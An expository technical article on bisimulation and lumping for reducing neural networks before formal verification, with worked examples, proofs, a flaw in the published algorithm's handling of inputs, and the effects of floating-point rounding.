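# Bisimulation between neural networks: exact equivalence, delta-bisimulation and what each guarantees

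## Neural networks, verification and bisimulation: the background

Bisimulation between neural networks is a method for replacing a network with a smaller one that computes the same outputs. It groups the neurons in each layer and merges each group into one neuron. A looser form, delta-bisimulation, also merges neurons that differ slightly, so the smaller network only approximates the original. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) introduced both forms. The term and much of the reasoning come from the theory of transition systems, where computer scientists have used bisimulation since around 1980 to decide when two systems behave alike. The main use is in verification, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves correctly on every input of a stated kind. Such proofs require a lot of computation as networks grow.

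### Layered networks

A feedforward network consists of neurons in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. One or more hidden layers follow, and the output layer gives the result. Each neuron after the input layer takes the values of the neurons in the layer before, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. For a neuron t in layer i, the formula is

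vᵢ(t) = A( Σₛ Wᵢ(s, t) · vᵢ₋₁(s) + bᵢ(t) )

where s runs over the neurons of layer i−1, vᵢ₋₁(s) is the value of neuron s, Wᵢ(s, t) is the weight on the edge from s to t, bᵢ(t) is the bias and A is the activation function of t. Applying the formula layer after layer turns an input x into an output f(x).

The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers would compute only a linear function, which a single layer could also compute.

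A very small network will serve for the rest of this section. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output, with every bias equal to zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

On the input (1, 0.5), the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5, so y = 2. On the input (−1, 0.5), both sums are negative, so both hidden neurons output zero and y = 0.

The Lipschitz constant of a function bounds how far its output can move when its input moves. It is the smallest number L such that, for any two inputs, the distance between the outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. Prabhakar measures distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate, and so does the example here. ReLU and tanh have Lipschitz constant 1, and the sigmoid has constant 1/4 because its slope is never steeper than that. None of the three increases the distance between two inputs.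 A whole network also has a finite constant if its activation functions do. The small network's constant is 2, so shifting each input by 0.1 can shift y by up to 0.2.

Finding the exact constant of a large network is hard, so people often multiply the bounds for each layer to get an upper bound instead. In the small network, each layer can at most double a difference, so the product is 4, twice the true value. This overestimate compounds with each added layer, which matters later, when an error made in one layer passes through all the layers after it.

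### The verification question

Neural network verification checks whether a network f has the property that it maps every input in a set X into a set Y of acceptable outputs. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If they can show that none exists, the property holds.

The most studied example is local robustness. For an image that a classifier correctly labels "cat", X contains every image whose pixel values all lie within some small radius r of the original's (papers usually write ε for this radius, which is unrelated to the error of a merged network). The classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so Y contains all score lists in which "cat" has the highest score. The property then means that changing the pixel values by at most r each never changes the label.

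Testing cannot settle such a question. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² images to test, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A verifier must also cover all the values in between.

The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can produce from inputs in X. The property holds exactly when this set lies inside Y. In the small network, if both inputs range over the interval from −1 to 1, the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 2, so the property "y never exceeds 3" holds and "y never exceeds 1" does not.

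Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation, so many tools compute a larger set that is sure to contain the exact one. The method that takes the least computation is to push intervals through the layers. For the small network, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2, so each hidden neuron ranges from 0 to 2, and their sum appears to range from 0 to 4, although its true upper limit is 2. The bound is too high because the intervals don't capture that a large x₂ which raises h₁ also lowers h₂. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the same pair of sums without the ReLU step, and the interval method again produces a range twice as wide as the true one.

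The interval from 0 to 4 is enough to prove that y never exceeds 5, but not that y never exceeds 3. Although the second property is also true, a verifier using this interval must return "unknown". Interval propagation is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It is not complete, because a complete method always reaches a definite answer if given enough time.

### Why size makes verification costly

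Verifiers achieve completeness by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes linear and easy to analyse. The small network has four cases. With both neurons on, y = 2x₁. With only one on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and with both off, y is 0. In every case y is at most 2, which proves "y never exceeds 3".

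Two neurons give four cases, and n neurons can give 2ⁿ, which is about 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 hidden neurons. Good verifiers discard most of these cases without checking each one. But the 2017 work on Reluplex, an early verifier, showed that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on the hardest instances.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the usual fast methods need to fit the weights, and further matrices built from them, on one graphics processor. The weights of one hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes. When they ran a standard bounding method on such a network with a batch of 2,048 inputs, memory use peaked at almost 27 gigabytes.

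The best evidence of how large a network current tools can handle comes from the yearly competition of verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results for thirteen tools. The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties posed about it. This result somewhat overstates what the tools can do, since the properties range from changes to a single pixel up to changes across the whole image, and a property is easier to prove over a small input set X.

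The same tools still fail to settle some questions about much smaller networks. On two classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 robustness questions within the limit of 100 seconds each, after the benchmark's organisers had removed the easiest images. A fairer test ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 unselected test images per network. On the worst of the six, it ran out of time on 14 percent of the images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

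Verifying small networks has become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. Verification tools once took days to answer some of the standard questions about them and never finished others. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question.

The size at which verification stops working depends on the network, how it was trained and how large a set X the property covers. But Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, judge that every existing verifier is workable only on networks far smaller than a foundation model, the kind of large pretrained network behind today's chatbots and many robots. In their own robots, they verify only a small final module with two layers of 32 neurons, so the proof does not cover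 the large model.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses Relusplitter, a program that takes a network and a property and builds a second network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes. Bisimulation is meant to make verification easier by shrinking the network first.

### Bisimulation between transition systems

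A transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them. It can describe a program, a protocol or a vending machine. A relation between states is a bisimulation if related states can match each other's steps. If p and q are related, then for every step p can take, q must be able to take a step with the same label to a state related to the one p reaches. The same must hold with p and q exchanged. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their starting states.

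Suppose two machines sell tea. Machine P starts in state p₀. A coin takes it to p₁ or p₂, and the buyer cannot control which. From either state it serves tea and returns to p₀. Machine Q has only two states. A coin takes it from q₀ to q₁, and it returns to q₀ when it serves tea. If we relate p₀ to q₀, and both p₁ and p₂ to q₁, every step of one machine can be matched by a step of the other to a related state, so the machines are bisimilar. Merging p₁ and p₂ in P gives Q.

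The two machines are no longer bisimilar if p₂ serves coffee instead of tea and q₁ offers a choice of both. They still allow exactly the same sequences of steps, in which a coin is repeatedly followed by tea or coffee. But q₁ can take a coffee step that p₁ cannot match and a tea step that p₂ cannot match. A buyer would notice that coffee is available after every coin with Q but sometimes isn't with P.

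"After every coin, coffee is available" is a branching-time property because it concerns the choices still open at a state, which a list of completed runs does not show. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same branching-time properties, as expressed in the commonly used logics. An engineer can therefore merge the bisimilar states of a large system, check the smaller system that results, and apply the result to the large one. The bisimulation condition covers only one step at a time, but agreement over whole runs follows by induction, since each matched step ends in states that can match each other's next step.

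When steps are probabilistic, matching them one at a time is too strict. Probabilistic bisimulation, which Larsen and Skou introduced in 1991, instead requires two related states to have the same total probability of moving into each group of related states. Suppose u₁ and u₂ form one group and w forms another. State s moves to u₁ with probability 0.5, to u₂ with 0.3 and to w with 0.2, while state t does so with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Neither of s's steps into the first group has the same probability as either of t's, but both states enter that group with total probability 0.8 and w with 0.2, so they meet the requirement.

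Prabhakar's bisimulation for neural networks is similar to the probabilistic version, with weights in place of probabilities. Both compare totals over groups, but Prabhakar's adds the weights coming into a neuron, while the probabilistic version adds the probabilities going out of a state. Delta-bisimulation, the looser form, has a precursor in the approximate bisimulation that control theorists use for dynamical systems. In reinforcement learning, bisimulation is a relation between the states of an agent's environment, and it simplifies the environment while leaving the agent's network unchanged.

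### Why carry the idea over to networks

Engineers already shrink networks by pruning, which removes weights or neurons that seem to contribute little, and by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Both can work well in practice, and the usual evidence is that the small network scores about as well as the large one on test examples. Prabhakar objects that such techniques typically come without formal guarantees about how the two networks relate. Two classifiers can agree on ten thousand test images and still disagree on an image that differs only slightly from one of them, and robustness properties cover such nearby images.

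This does not matter if the small network replaces the original in service, because an engineer can then verify the small network directly. But if the original stays in service and the small network is used only for the proof, the result does not carry over to the original until someone has shown how far apart the two networks' outputs can be on every input in X.

Bisimulation compares the two networks' weights, biases and activation functions one layer at a time, without searching through the inputs. One could instead try to use a verifier to check directly whether the networks' outputs ever differ by more than some amount, but the verifier would have to analyse both networks together, including the large one that already required too much computation to analyse.

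## Exact bisimulation: merging neurons without changing the output

Two neurons can have different incoming weights and still produce the same value on every input. Suppose neurons a and b in one layer always have equal values. In the next layer, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + 3b) always produces the same value as one that computes ReLU(2a + 2b), since both equal ReLU(4a). Exact bisimulation finds such neurons from the weights alone and merges them.

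### Pre-sums and the reduced network

Prabhakar's definition rests on the pre-sum, which is the total weight that a neuron t in layer i receives from a group S of neurons in the layer before:

PreSumᵢ(S, t) = Σₛ Wᵢ(s, t)

where s runs over the members of S. The two neurons above have the same pre-sum from the group {a, b}, because 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 are both 4.

A partition divides the neurons of every layer into groups that do not overlap. It is an NN-bisimulation if any two neurons t₁ and t₂ in the same group meet three conditions:

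1. They have the same activation function.
2. They have the same bias.
3. For every group S in the previous layer, PreSumᵢ(S, t₁) = PreSumᵢ(S, t₂).

The reduced network has one neuron for each group. The neuron for a group T has the activation function and bias of any one member t of T. The weight from the neuron for a group S to the neuron for T is PreSumᵢ(S, t). The choice of t doesn't matter, because the three conditions make the activation function, bias and PreSumᵢ(S, t) the same for every member of T.

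A small network adapted from Prabhakar's own example shows how this works. It has two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, and every bias is zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + 3h₂ + h₃), g₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃)

y = g₁ + 2g₂

Put h₁ and h₂ in one group, g₁ and g₂ in another, and leave every other neuron in a group of its own. The neurons h₁ and h₂ receive weight 1 from x₁ and weight 2 from x₂, so they meet the third condition. The neurons g₁ and g₂ receive 4 in total from {h₁, h₂} and 1 from {h₃}, so they meet it too, although their individual weights differ. With H for the first group and G for the second, the reduced network is

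H = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), G = ReLU(4H + h₃), y = 3G

The merged neuron H keeps the incoming weights of one member (1 and 2), while its outgoing weights are the sums of the members' outgoing weights. Adding the incoming weights too would make H's value twice as large as it should be.

On the input (1, 1), the original network has h₁ = h₂ = 3 and h₃ = 0, so g₁ = g₂ = 12 and y = 12 + 24 = 36. The reduced network has H = 3 and G = 12, and also gives y = 36. On the input (2, −0.5), where h₃ is also active, both networks give 19.5. The reduced network has three hidden neurons instead of five and seven weights instead of fourteen.

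### Why the outputs agree

To show that the networks agree on every input, not just in the two examples, Prabhakar proves two lemmas about a single layer and then applies them layer by layer.

Lemma 1 is that related neurons keep equal values. Suppose that in layer i−1 all the neurons of each group have the same value, and write v(S) for the value that the members of S share. Take two neurons t₁ and t₂ from one group in layer i. The weighted sum that t₁ computes has one term for each neuron in the previous layer. If we collect these terms group by group, the terms from S add up to PreSumᵢ(S, t₁) · v(S), because v(S) is a common factor. The value of t₁ is therefore

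vᵢ(t₁) = A( Σ PreSumᵢ(S, t₁) · v(S) + bᵢ(t₁) )

with the sum running over the groups S of layer i−1. Now replace t₁ with t₂. The third condition leaves every pre-sum unchanged, and the other two leave the bias and the activation function A unchanged. So t₂ has the same value as t₁.

By Lemma 2, merging before a layer gives the same result as merging after it. When all members of each group have equal values, we can shorten the list of a layer's values to one number per group. In the example, the first hidden layer's values on (1, 1) are (3, 3, 0), which shorten to (3, 0). In the original network, the next layer's values are (12, 12), which shorten to 12. Starting from (3, 0), the reduced network also gives 4 · 3 + 0 = 12. The results always match because the merged neuron computes exactly the formula above, with the pre-sums as its weights and the same bias and activation function.

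Theorem 1 follows by induction. If the input values are equal within each input group, then by Lemma 1 the values are equal within each group of the first hidden layer, then of the second, and so on to the output. By Lemma 2, each layer of the reduced network holds the shortened version of the original layer's values, so the two outputs agree.

The proof assumes nothing about the activation function except that the neurons in a group share it, so it works for ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and even functions with jumps. Prabhakar contrasts this with earlier work on equivalence that covered only ReLU networks. The theorem also makes an assumption about the input, which matters when an algorithm chooses the groups.

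### Why incoming sums are enough

The definition places no condition on outgoing weights. In the example, g₁ has weight 1 to the output and g₂ has weight 2, so the merged neuron has weight 3. Prabhakar finds it surprising that incoming sums suffice, because paths through a network both branch and merge at every layer. Probabilistic bisimulation uses outgoing sums instead.

The theory of Markov chains, which are systems that jump between states at random, has both kinds of condition. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (Romanello, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Ordinary lumpability requires all states in a group to have the same total rate of jumps to every other group. The smaller chain, which has one state per group, then gives the correct total probability of each group, but the states within a group may have different probabilities.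 Exact lumpability requires all states in a group to have the same total rate of incoming jumps from each group. The states in a group are then equally probable in the long run, which is the counterpart of Lemma 1.

*Minimization of Dynamical Systems over Monoids* (Argyris, Lluch Lafuente and colleagues, 2022) describes the same division for dynamical systems in general. Forward bisimulations, which include the probabilistic kind, depend on outgoing transitions and preserve the sum of a group's values, while backward bisimulations depend on incoming transitions. In these terms, Prabhakar's bisimulation is backward.

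For neurons, knowing the sum of a group's values is usually not enough. Take a network with one input:

u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(−x), y = u + v

Both hidden neurons have weight 1 to the output, so a rule based on outgoing weights would merge them into one neuron representing u + v. Its incoming weight would be 1 − 1 = 0, so it would always output zero, but the original network outputs 2 when x = 2. Without the ReLU, u + v would be x − x = 0, and the merge would be correct. With the ReLU, the merge fails because the ReLU of the sum here differs from the sum of the ReLUs. Merging neurons with equal values avoids this error because one value determines all the others.

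Argyris and colleagues define forward bisimulations for nonlinear systems. They require that whenever two states have equal group sums, the states that follow them also have equal group sums. Checking this for a neural network would require reasoning about the nonlinear functions themselves, whereas Prabhakar's condition needs only additions and comparisons of weights.

*Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Romanello and Piazza, 2024) proposes a pruning method based on lumpability. The method preserves a network's exact behaviour and, like bisimulation, uses neither data nor further training.

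### Finding the coarsest bisimulation

Every network has at least one NN-bisimulation, in which each neuron is in its own group and nothing merges. The coarsest NN-bisimulation, which has the largest groups, is the useful one. Finding it by trying every partition is impractical, because a single layer of 50 neurons can be partitioned in more than 10⁴⁷ ways.

Prabhakar's minimisation algorithm starts with the largest possible groups, putting neurons of the same layer together if they share a bias and an activation function, and splits groups only when necessary. It looks for a group S and a group T in the next layer whose members do not all have the same pre-sum from S. It then splits T so that only members with the same pre-sum stay together, and repeats this until no such pair is left.

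In the worked example, suppose each input starts in its own group. The hidden layers start as {h₁, h₂, h₃} and {g₁, g₂}, since all biases are zero and all activation functions are ReLU. The pre-sums from {x₁} are all 1, so they don't split the first hidden layer. The pre-sums from {x₂} are 2, 2 and −1, so the algorithm separates h₃ from h₁ and h₂. In the second hidden layer, g₁ and g₂ stay together because both have a pre-sum of 4 from {h₁, h₂} and 1 from {h₃}. The algorithm stops with the partition given earlier.

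The splitting always stops, because each split adds a group and there cannot be more groups than neurons. When it stops, all three conditions hold, so the result is an NN-bisimulation.

The algorithm returns the coarsest NN-bisimulation because it never separates two neurons that another NN-bisimulation would merge. Let P be any other NN-bisimulation. At the start, each group of P lies inside one of the algorithm's groups, because the members of a group of P share a bias and an activation function. Suppose this is still true when the algorithm is about to split T according to the pre-sums from S. Let t₁ and t₂ be two members of T that P puts in the same group. S is a union of groups of P, and t₁ and t₂ have the same pre-sum from each of these groups. Their total pre-sums from S are therefore equal, so the split keeps t₁ and t₂ together.

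Checking whether a given partition is an NN-bisimulation takes time proportional to m, the number of weights, because one pass over the weights yields all the pre-sums. The full algorithm repeats this pass after each split. Prabhakar bounds its running time by O(n̂(m + n log n)), where n is the number of neurons and n̂ is the number left after merging. This bound is polynomial, whereas exact verification can take exponential time.

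### The same theorem for weighted graphs

Boldi, Velarde and Makse (2026), in *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*, arrive at the same construction from graph theory. They study directed graphs whose edges carry labels that can be added, such as real numbers. The M stands for a commutative monoid, a set with an addition that has a zero and gives the same total in any order. An M-fibration maps one graph onto another, usually smaller, graph. If an edge e of the smaller graph points to a node y, then for every original node mapped to y, the labels on its incoming edges that map to e must add up to the label of e.

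Boldi and colleagues prove that each such map corresponds to a partition in which all nodes in a group receive the same total from every group. For real-valued weights, this is the third condition of NN-bisimulation. To include biases, they add an extra node with an edge to every neuron and label each edge with that neuron's bias. Neurons with equal biases then receive the same weight from the extra node.

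Boldi and colleagues' main theorem is that every graph has a smallest version under these maps, the minimum base, which is unique except for the names of its nodes. Prabhakar's proof that the coarsest bisimulation exists already settles which neurons merge. Boldi and colleagues also show that merging only some of the eligible nodes and continuing later leads to the same minimum base, so an engineer can stop early and resume without losing any possible reduction.

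Labels don't have to be numbers. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, Boldi and colleagues use the channels as nodes and the filters as labels, and add filters entry by entry. The theorem then applies to whole channels, whereas Prabhakar's definition deals with single neurons.

They also give a faster algorithm. Their simple version takes O(mn) time for a network with m edges and n nodes, which is close to Prabhakar's bound when few neurons merge. A technique that Paige and Tarjan published in 1987, which always processes the smaller part of a split group, reduces this to O(m log n). One network tested in the paper has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. If nothing merges, Prabhakar's bound for this network is about 330 million steps and the faster algorithm's is under 3 million, ignoring constant factors.

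Layered networks allow an even simpler procedure. The groups in a layer depend only on those in the layer before, so a single pass from front to back is enough. At each layer, the procedure lists every neuron's pre-sums from the previous layer's groups, then merges neurons with identical lists, biases and activation functions. This still finds the coarsest bisimulation, because larger groups in one layer never prevent a merge in the next.

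### Why the inputs must stay separate

The algorithm as printed has a flaw. Its first line puts all the input neurons into a single group, and no later step can split that group, because input neurons have no incoming weights. The resulting grouping satisfies the definition of an NN-bisimulation, which places no condition on how to group the input neurons. But Theorem 1 covers only input vectors that give equal values to all neurons in a group, so the guarantee holds only when every coordinate of the input vector is the same. For an image classifier with the usual eight bits of brightness, the guarantee covers only the 256 images of one uniform shade of grey.

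The following network shows how badly this can fail:

p = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), q = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂), y = p − q

Both p and q have pre-sum 4 from the group {x₁, x₂}, so the printed algorithm merges them. The weight from the merged neuron to the output is 1 − 1 = 0, so the reduced network outputs zero on every input. The original network also outputs zero on (1, 1), where p and q are both 4, but on (0, 1) p is 3 and q is 2, so y = 1. A verifier would correctly prove that the reduced network's output never exceeds 0.5, but the original's output does.

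The printed algorithm also fails on the worked example. It still finds the groups {h₁, h₂} and {g₁, g₂}, but it replaces the two inputs with a single input X. The pre-sum of h₃ from the inputs is 1 − 1 = 0, so h₃ disappears and the network reduces to y = 36X for positive X. The original network outputs 15 on (1, 0) and 24 on (0, 1), but the reduced network cannot distinguish these two inputs.

Prabhakar notes that the input and output neurons of the two networks correspond one to one if they are not grouped, but the algorithm doesn't prevent such grouping. Starting with every input and every output in its own group fixes this. Each input group then has only one member, so Theorem 1 covers every possible input. The argument about the coarsest bisimulation still works, and the algorithm now finds the coarsest bisimulation that keeps all inputs and outputs separate.

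Other methods restrict from the start which neurons or variables can be merged. Boldi and colleagues freeze the input and output layers when they compress a network. Argyris and colleagues prove for their own systems that any starting partition has a unique coarsest bisimulation that refines it. They use the starting partition to keep chosen variables separate.

Merging outputs does less harm than merging inputs, because if the inputs are kept separate, two output neurons merge only if they always have the same value. But a property such as "the score for cat is higher than the score for dog" is awkward to state if one neuron holds both scores, so keeping the outputs separate too is simpler.

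### Every reduction starts with exact duplicates

Keeping each input in its own group limits how much exact bisimulation can merge. In the layer just before the first merge, every group has one member, so the pre-sum from each group is the weight on a single edge. The third condition then requires any two neurons that merge in the next layer to have identical weights on every incoming edge. They must also share a bias and an activation function, so they are exact duplicates.

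The worked example fits this pattern. The neurons h₁ and h₂ are duplicates, and g₁ and g₂ in the next layer can merge despite their different weights only because h₁ and h₂ merge. Changing the weight from x₂ to h₂ from 2 to 2.001, or one part in two thousand, removes every possible merge. The neurons h₁ and h₂ must stay apart because they are no longer duplicates, and g₁ and g₂ must then stay apart because their weights from h₁ differ (1 and 2).

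If no layer contains two neurons with identical incoming weights, biases and activation functions, the coarsest bisimulation is the network itself, and no neurons can be merged. This is usually the case for trained networks. Training normally starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, so two neurons are very unlikely to end up with hundreds of weights that match exactly. Boldi and colleagues ran their method with zero tolerance on three trained image classifiers with 400, 176 and 5,248 hidden units, and it merged no units in any of them.

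Duplicates are more likely when weights can take only a few values. A layer with five inputs, no biases and weights of −1, 0 or 1 has only 3⁵ = 243 possible neurons. If it had 50 neurons with weights chosen at random, it would contain about five pairs of duplicates on average. With 100 inputs, the expected number would be practically zero. Exact merging could also help with networks that someone has widened by copying neurons.

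The coarsest bisimulation gives the smallest network that merging bisimilar neurons can produce. A smaller network may still give the same outputs, because two networks can compute the same function without being bisimilar.

### Properties carry over in both directions

When exact bisimulation does reduce a network without merging any input or output neurons, the reduced network is functionally equivalent to the original. A property therefore holds for the original exactly when it holds for the reduced network, so a verifier's proof for the reduced network applies to the original. Any counterexample the verifier finds makes the original fail too, so there is no need to check whether merging caused the failure. The two networks also have the same reachable set for every input set and the same Lipschitz constant.

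In the worked example, let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The reduced network's output is 12 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 3 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which reaches its maximum of 36 at (1, 1). Both networks therefore satisfy the property "y never exceeds 36" and violate "y never exceeds 35". Splitting every ReLU into cases gives at most 8 cases for the reduced network and 32 for the original.

The original and merged networks satisfy the same properties, but a particular tool may prove a property for one and not the other. Suppose that two duplicate neurons with values between 0 and 3 feed a neuron in the next layer with weights 3 and −2. Interval propagation treats the two values as unrelated, so it bounds their combined contribution between −6 and 9. Merging replaces them with one neuron of weight 3 − 2 = 1, which gives a tighter bound of 0 to 3.

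### What rounding changes

All these results assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that common machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, and that specialised hardware often uses 16 or even 8 bits. Each operation introduces a small rounding error, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Merging can change the rounding errors because it changes which operations the computer performs. For example, the original network computes h₁ + 3h₂ where the reduced network computes 4H.

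A computer that rounded every result to three significant digits would show the effect. On the input (1.1, 1.12), the worked example has h₁ = h₂ = 3.34 and h₃ = 0. For g₁, the product 3 · 3.34 = 10.02 rounds to 10.0, and adding 3.34 gives 13.34, which rounds to 13.3. For g₂, the sum 6.68 + 6.68 = 13.36 rounds to 13.4. The two neurons belong to the same group but no longer have the same value, so Lemma 1 fails. The original network outputs 40.1 and the reduced one outputs 40.2, while the exact answer is 40.08.

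Rounding can also affect the reduction itself by making equal pre-sums slightly different or unequal ones the same. A program can avoid this by adding the weights as exact fractions, since every floating-point number is a fraction. Even then, an exact pre-sum may need more digits than the 32-bit format can store.

How much this matters in practice depends on the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a robustness certification program that calculates without rounding, and looked for inputs that it had certified as robust but that the 32-bit network classified differently after a permitted change. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found such inputs only for changes of size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray found no wrongly certified test images at the sizes usually tested, 0.141 to 0.3. With 16-bit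 arithmetic, the failures appeared at changes of up to 9 × 10⁻³.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding far more harmful. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changed almost nothing, and the classifier still labelled 98.33 percent of test images correctly. But the large biases magnified the rounding errors about a million times, and at least 24 of the 9,549 images that the program certified as robust at the usual size were not robust. On a similarly altered classifier for colour images, at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

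This problem exists with or without exact bisimulation, which transfers a proof from one exact network to another, while the software in use runs a rounded version of the original. To extend the proof to that software, an engineer also needs a bound on how far rounding can move the original network's output for inputs in X. Murray computes such bounds for the region around each test image, in milliseconds per image. If rounding can move the output by at most r, then proving that the reduced network's exact output never exceeds c − r is enough to show that the original's rounded output never exceeds c.

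## Networks that compute the same function but are not bisimilar

Exact bisimulation is sufficient for functional equivalence but not necessary. Take a network with one input and four hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

The first two terms add up to x and the last two to −(x + 1), so the output is −1 for every x. A network with no hidden neurons and an output bias of −1 computes the same function. But no two of the four neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, so the coarsest bisimulation merges none of them. Reducing a network by bisimulation therefore does not always produce the smallest equivalent network.

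### Four redundant neurons that bisimulation keeps

Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number. In the following network, b is always twice a:

a = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), b = ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ + 2), y = a + 3b

On the input (1, 1), a is 4 and b is 8, so y = a + 3b = 28. Since b = 2a on every input, the single neuron a with outgoing weight 7 always gives the same output. Bisimulation does not merge a and b because their biases and weights differ. The factor relating b to a must be positive, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

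Tanh neurons cannot be rescaled in this way, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of all the incoming weights and the bias flips the sign of the value:

p = tanh(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5), q = tanh(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5), y = 3p + q

On (1, 0.5), p is about 0.462 and q about −0.462, so y is about 0.924, which equals 2p. Again one neuron is enough, but bisimulation keeps both. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer and one output is as small as possible if no hidden neuron is useless and no two can merge. Its weights are then unique except for the order of the neurons and sign flips like the one between p and q.

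A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output. In the network

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 5x₂), y = 2h₁ + 0 · h₂

deleting h₂ changes nothing, but bisimulation only merges neurons and never deletes them. Merging can even create useless neurons. If two duplicates have outgoing weights 3 and −3, the merged neuron has outgoing weight 0. A single pass from the output back to the input finds every neuron of this kind, including those that feed only useless neurons.

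A neuron can also equal a linear combination of several others. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of two ReLU neurons, so that neither is ever negative, and let the next layer be

g₁ = ReLU(h₁), g₂ = ReLU(h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), y = g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃

Then g₃ = g₁ + g₂, so y can be written without g₃ as 4g₁ + 5g₂. For h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, both formulas give 14. The substitution works only because h₁ and h₂ are never negative. If they were 1 and −1, ReLU(1 − 1) would be 0 but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) would be 1. A linear relation between neurons' weights does not by itself give a linear relation between their values.

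### Lumping: merging neurons up to a factor

Lumping methods handle the scaled ReLU neurons. Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping*, observe that Prabhakar's bisimulation is the same condition as exact lumpability, and they relax it by a factor. Each neuron t gets a positive number ρ(t). Two neurons t₁ and t₂ can share a group if

ρ(t₁) · b(t₁) = ρ(t₂) · b(t₂)

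and if, for every group S in the previous layer,

ρ(t₁) · PreSum(S, t₁) = ρ(t₂) · PreSum(S, t₂)

Setting every ρ to 1 gives back Prabhakar's conditions on biases and pre-sums. In the example with a and b, ρ(a) = 2 and ρ(b) = 1 satisfy both equations. The reduced network keeps one member of the group and adjusts its outgoing weights for the difference in scale. If it keeps a, the new weight is 2 · (1/2 + 3/1) = 7, as before.

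The method applies to ReLU and to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The proof uses only the fact that both functions satisfy A(r · z) = r · A(z) for positive r. The method does not apply to tanh, so it does not merge sign-flipped neurons. Ressi and colleagues keep each input and output in its own group, which avoids the flaw in Prabhakar's printed algorithm.

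The condition on pre-sums has a flaw of its own, which also appears in the fuller version that the same authors published in 2024, *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*. It fails when scaled neurons in one layer feed neurons in the next:

u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(2x), v = ReLU(u₁), t = ReLU(u₂), y = v + t

The neurons u₁ and u₂ correctly form a group. Both v and t then receive a total weight of 1 from that group, so they count as equal under the condition, although t is always twice v. On x = 1 the original output is 3, but the reduced network gives 2 or 4, depending on whether it keeps v or t.

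Dividing each weight by the ρ of the neuron it comes from before adding corrects the error. With ρ(u₁) = 2 and ρ(u₂) = 1, v receives 1/2 and t receives 1. They can still merge, now with the correct factor of 2, and the output is 3 again. The proof in the 2024 paper merges one layer at a time and updates the weights before moving to the next layer. A program that does the same also avoids the error.

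Both papers state that lumping takes time proportional to the number of weights, but the algorithm printed in 2024 compares neurons in pairs, so its running time grows with the square of a layer's width. A program can come close to the stated time by dividing each neuron's pre-sums and bias by the largest absolute value among them, then looking for neurons with identical lists. This is ordinary bisimulation with a rescaling step at each layer, so including the scaled case adds almost no running time.

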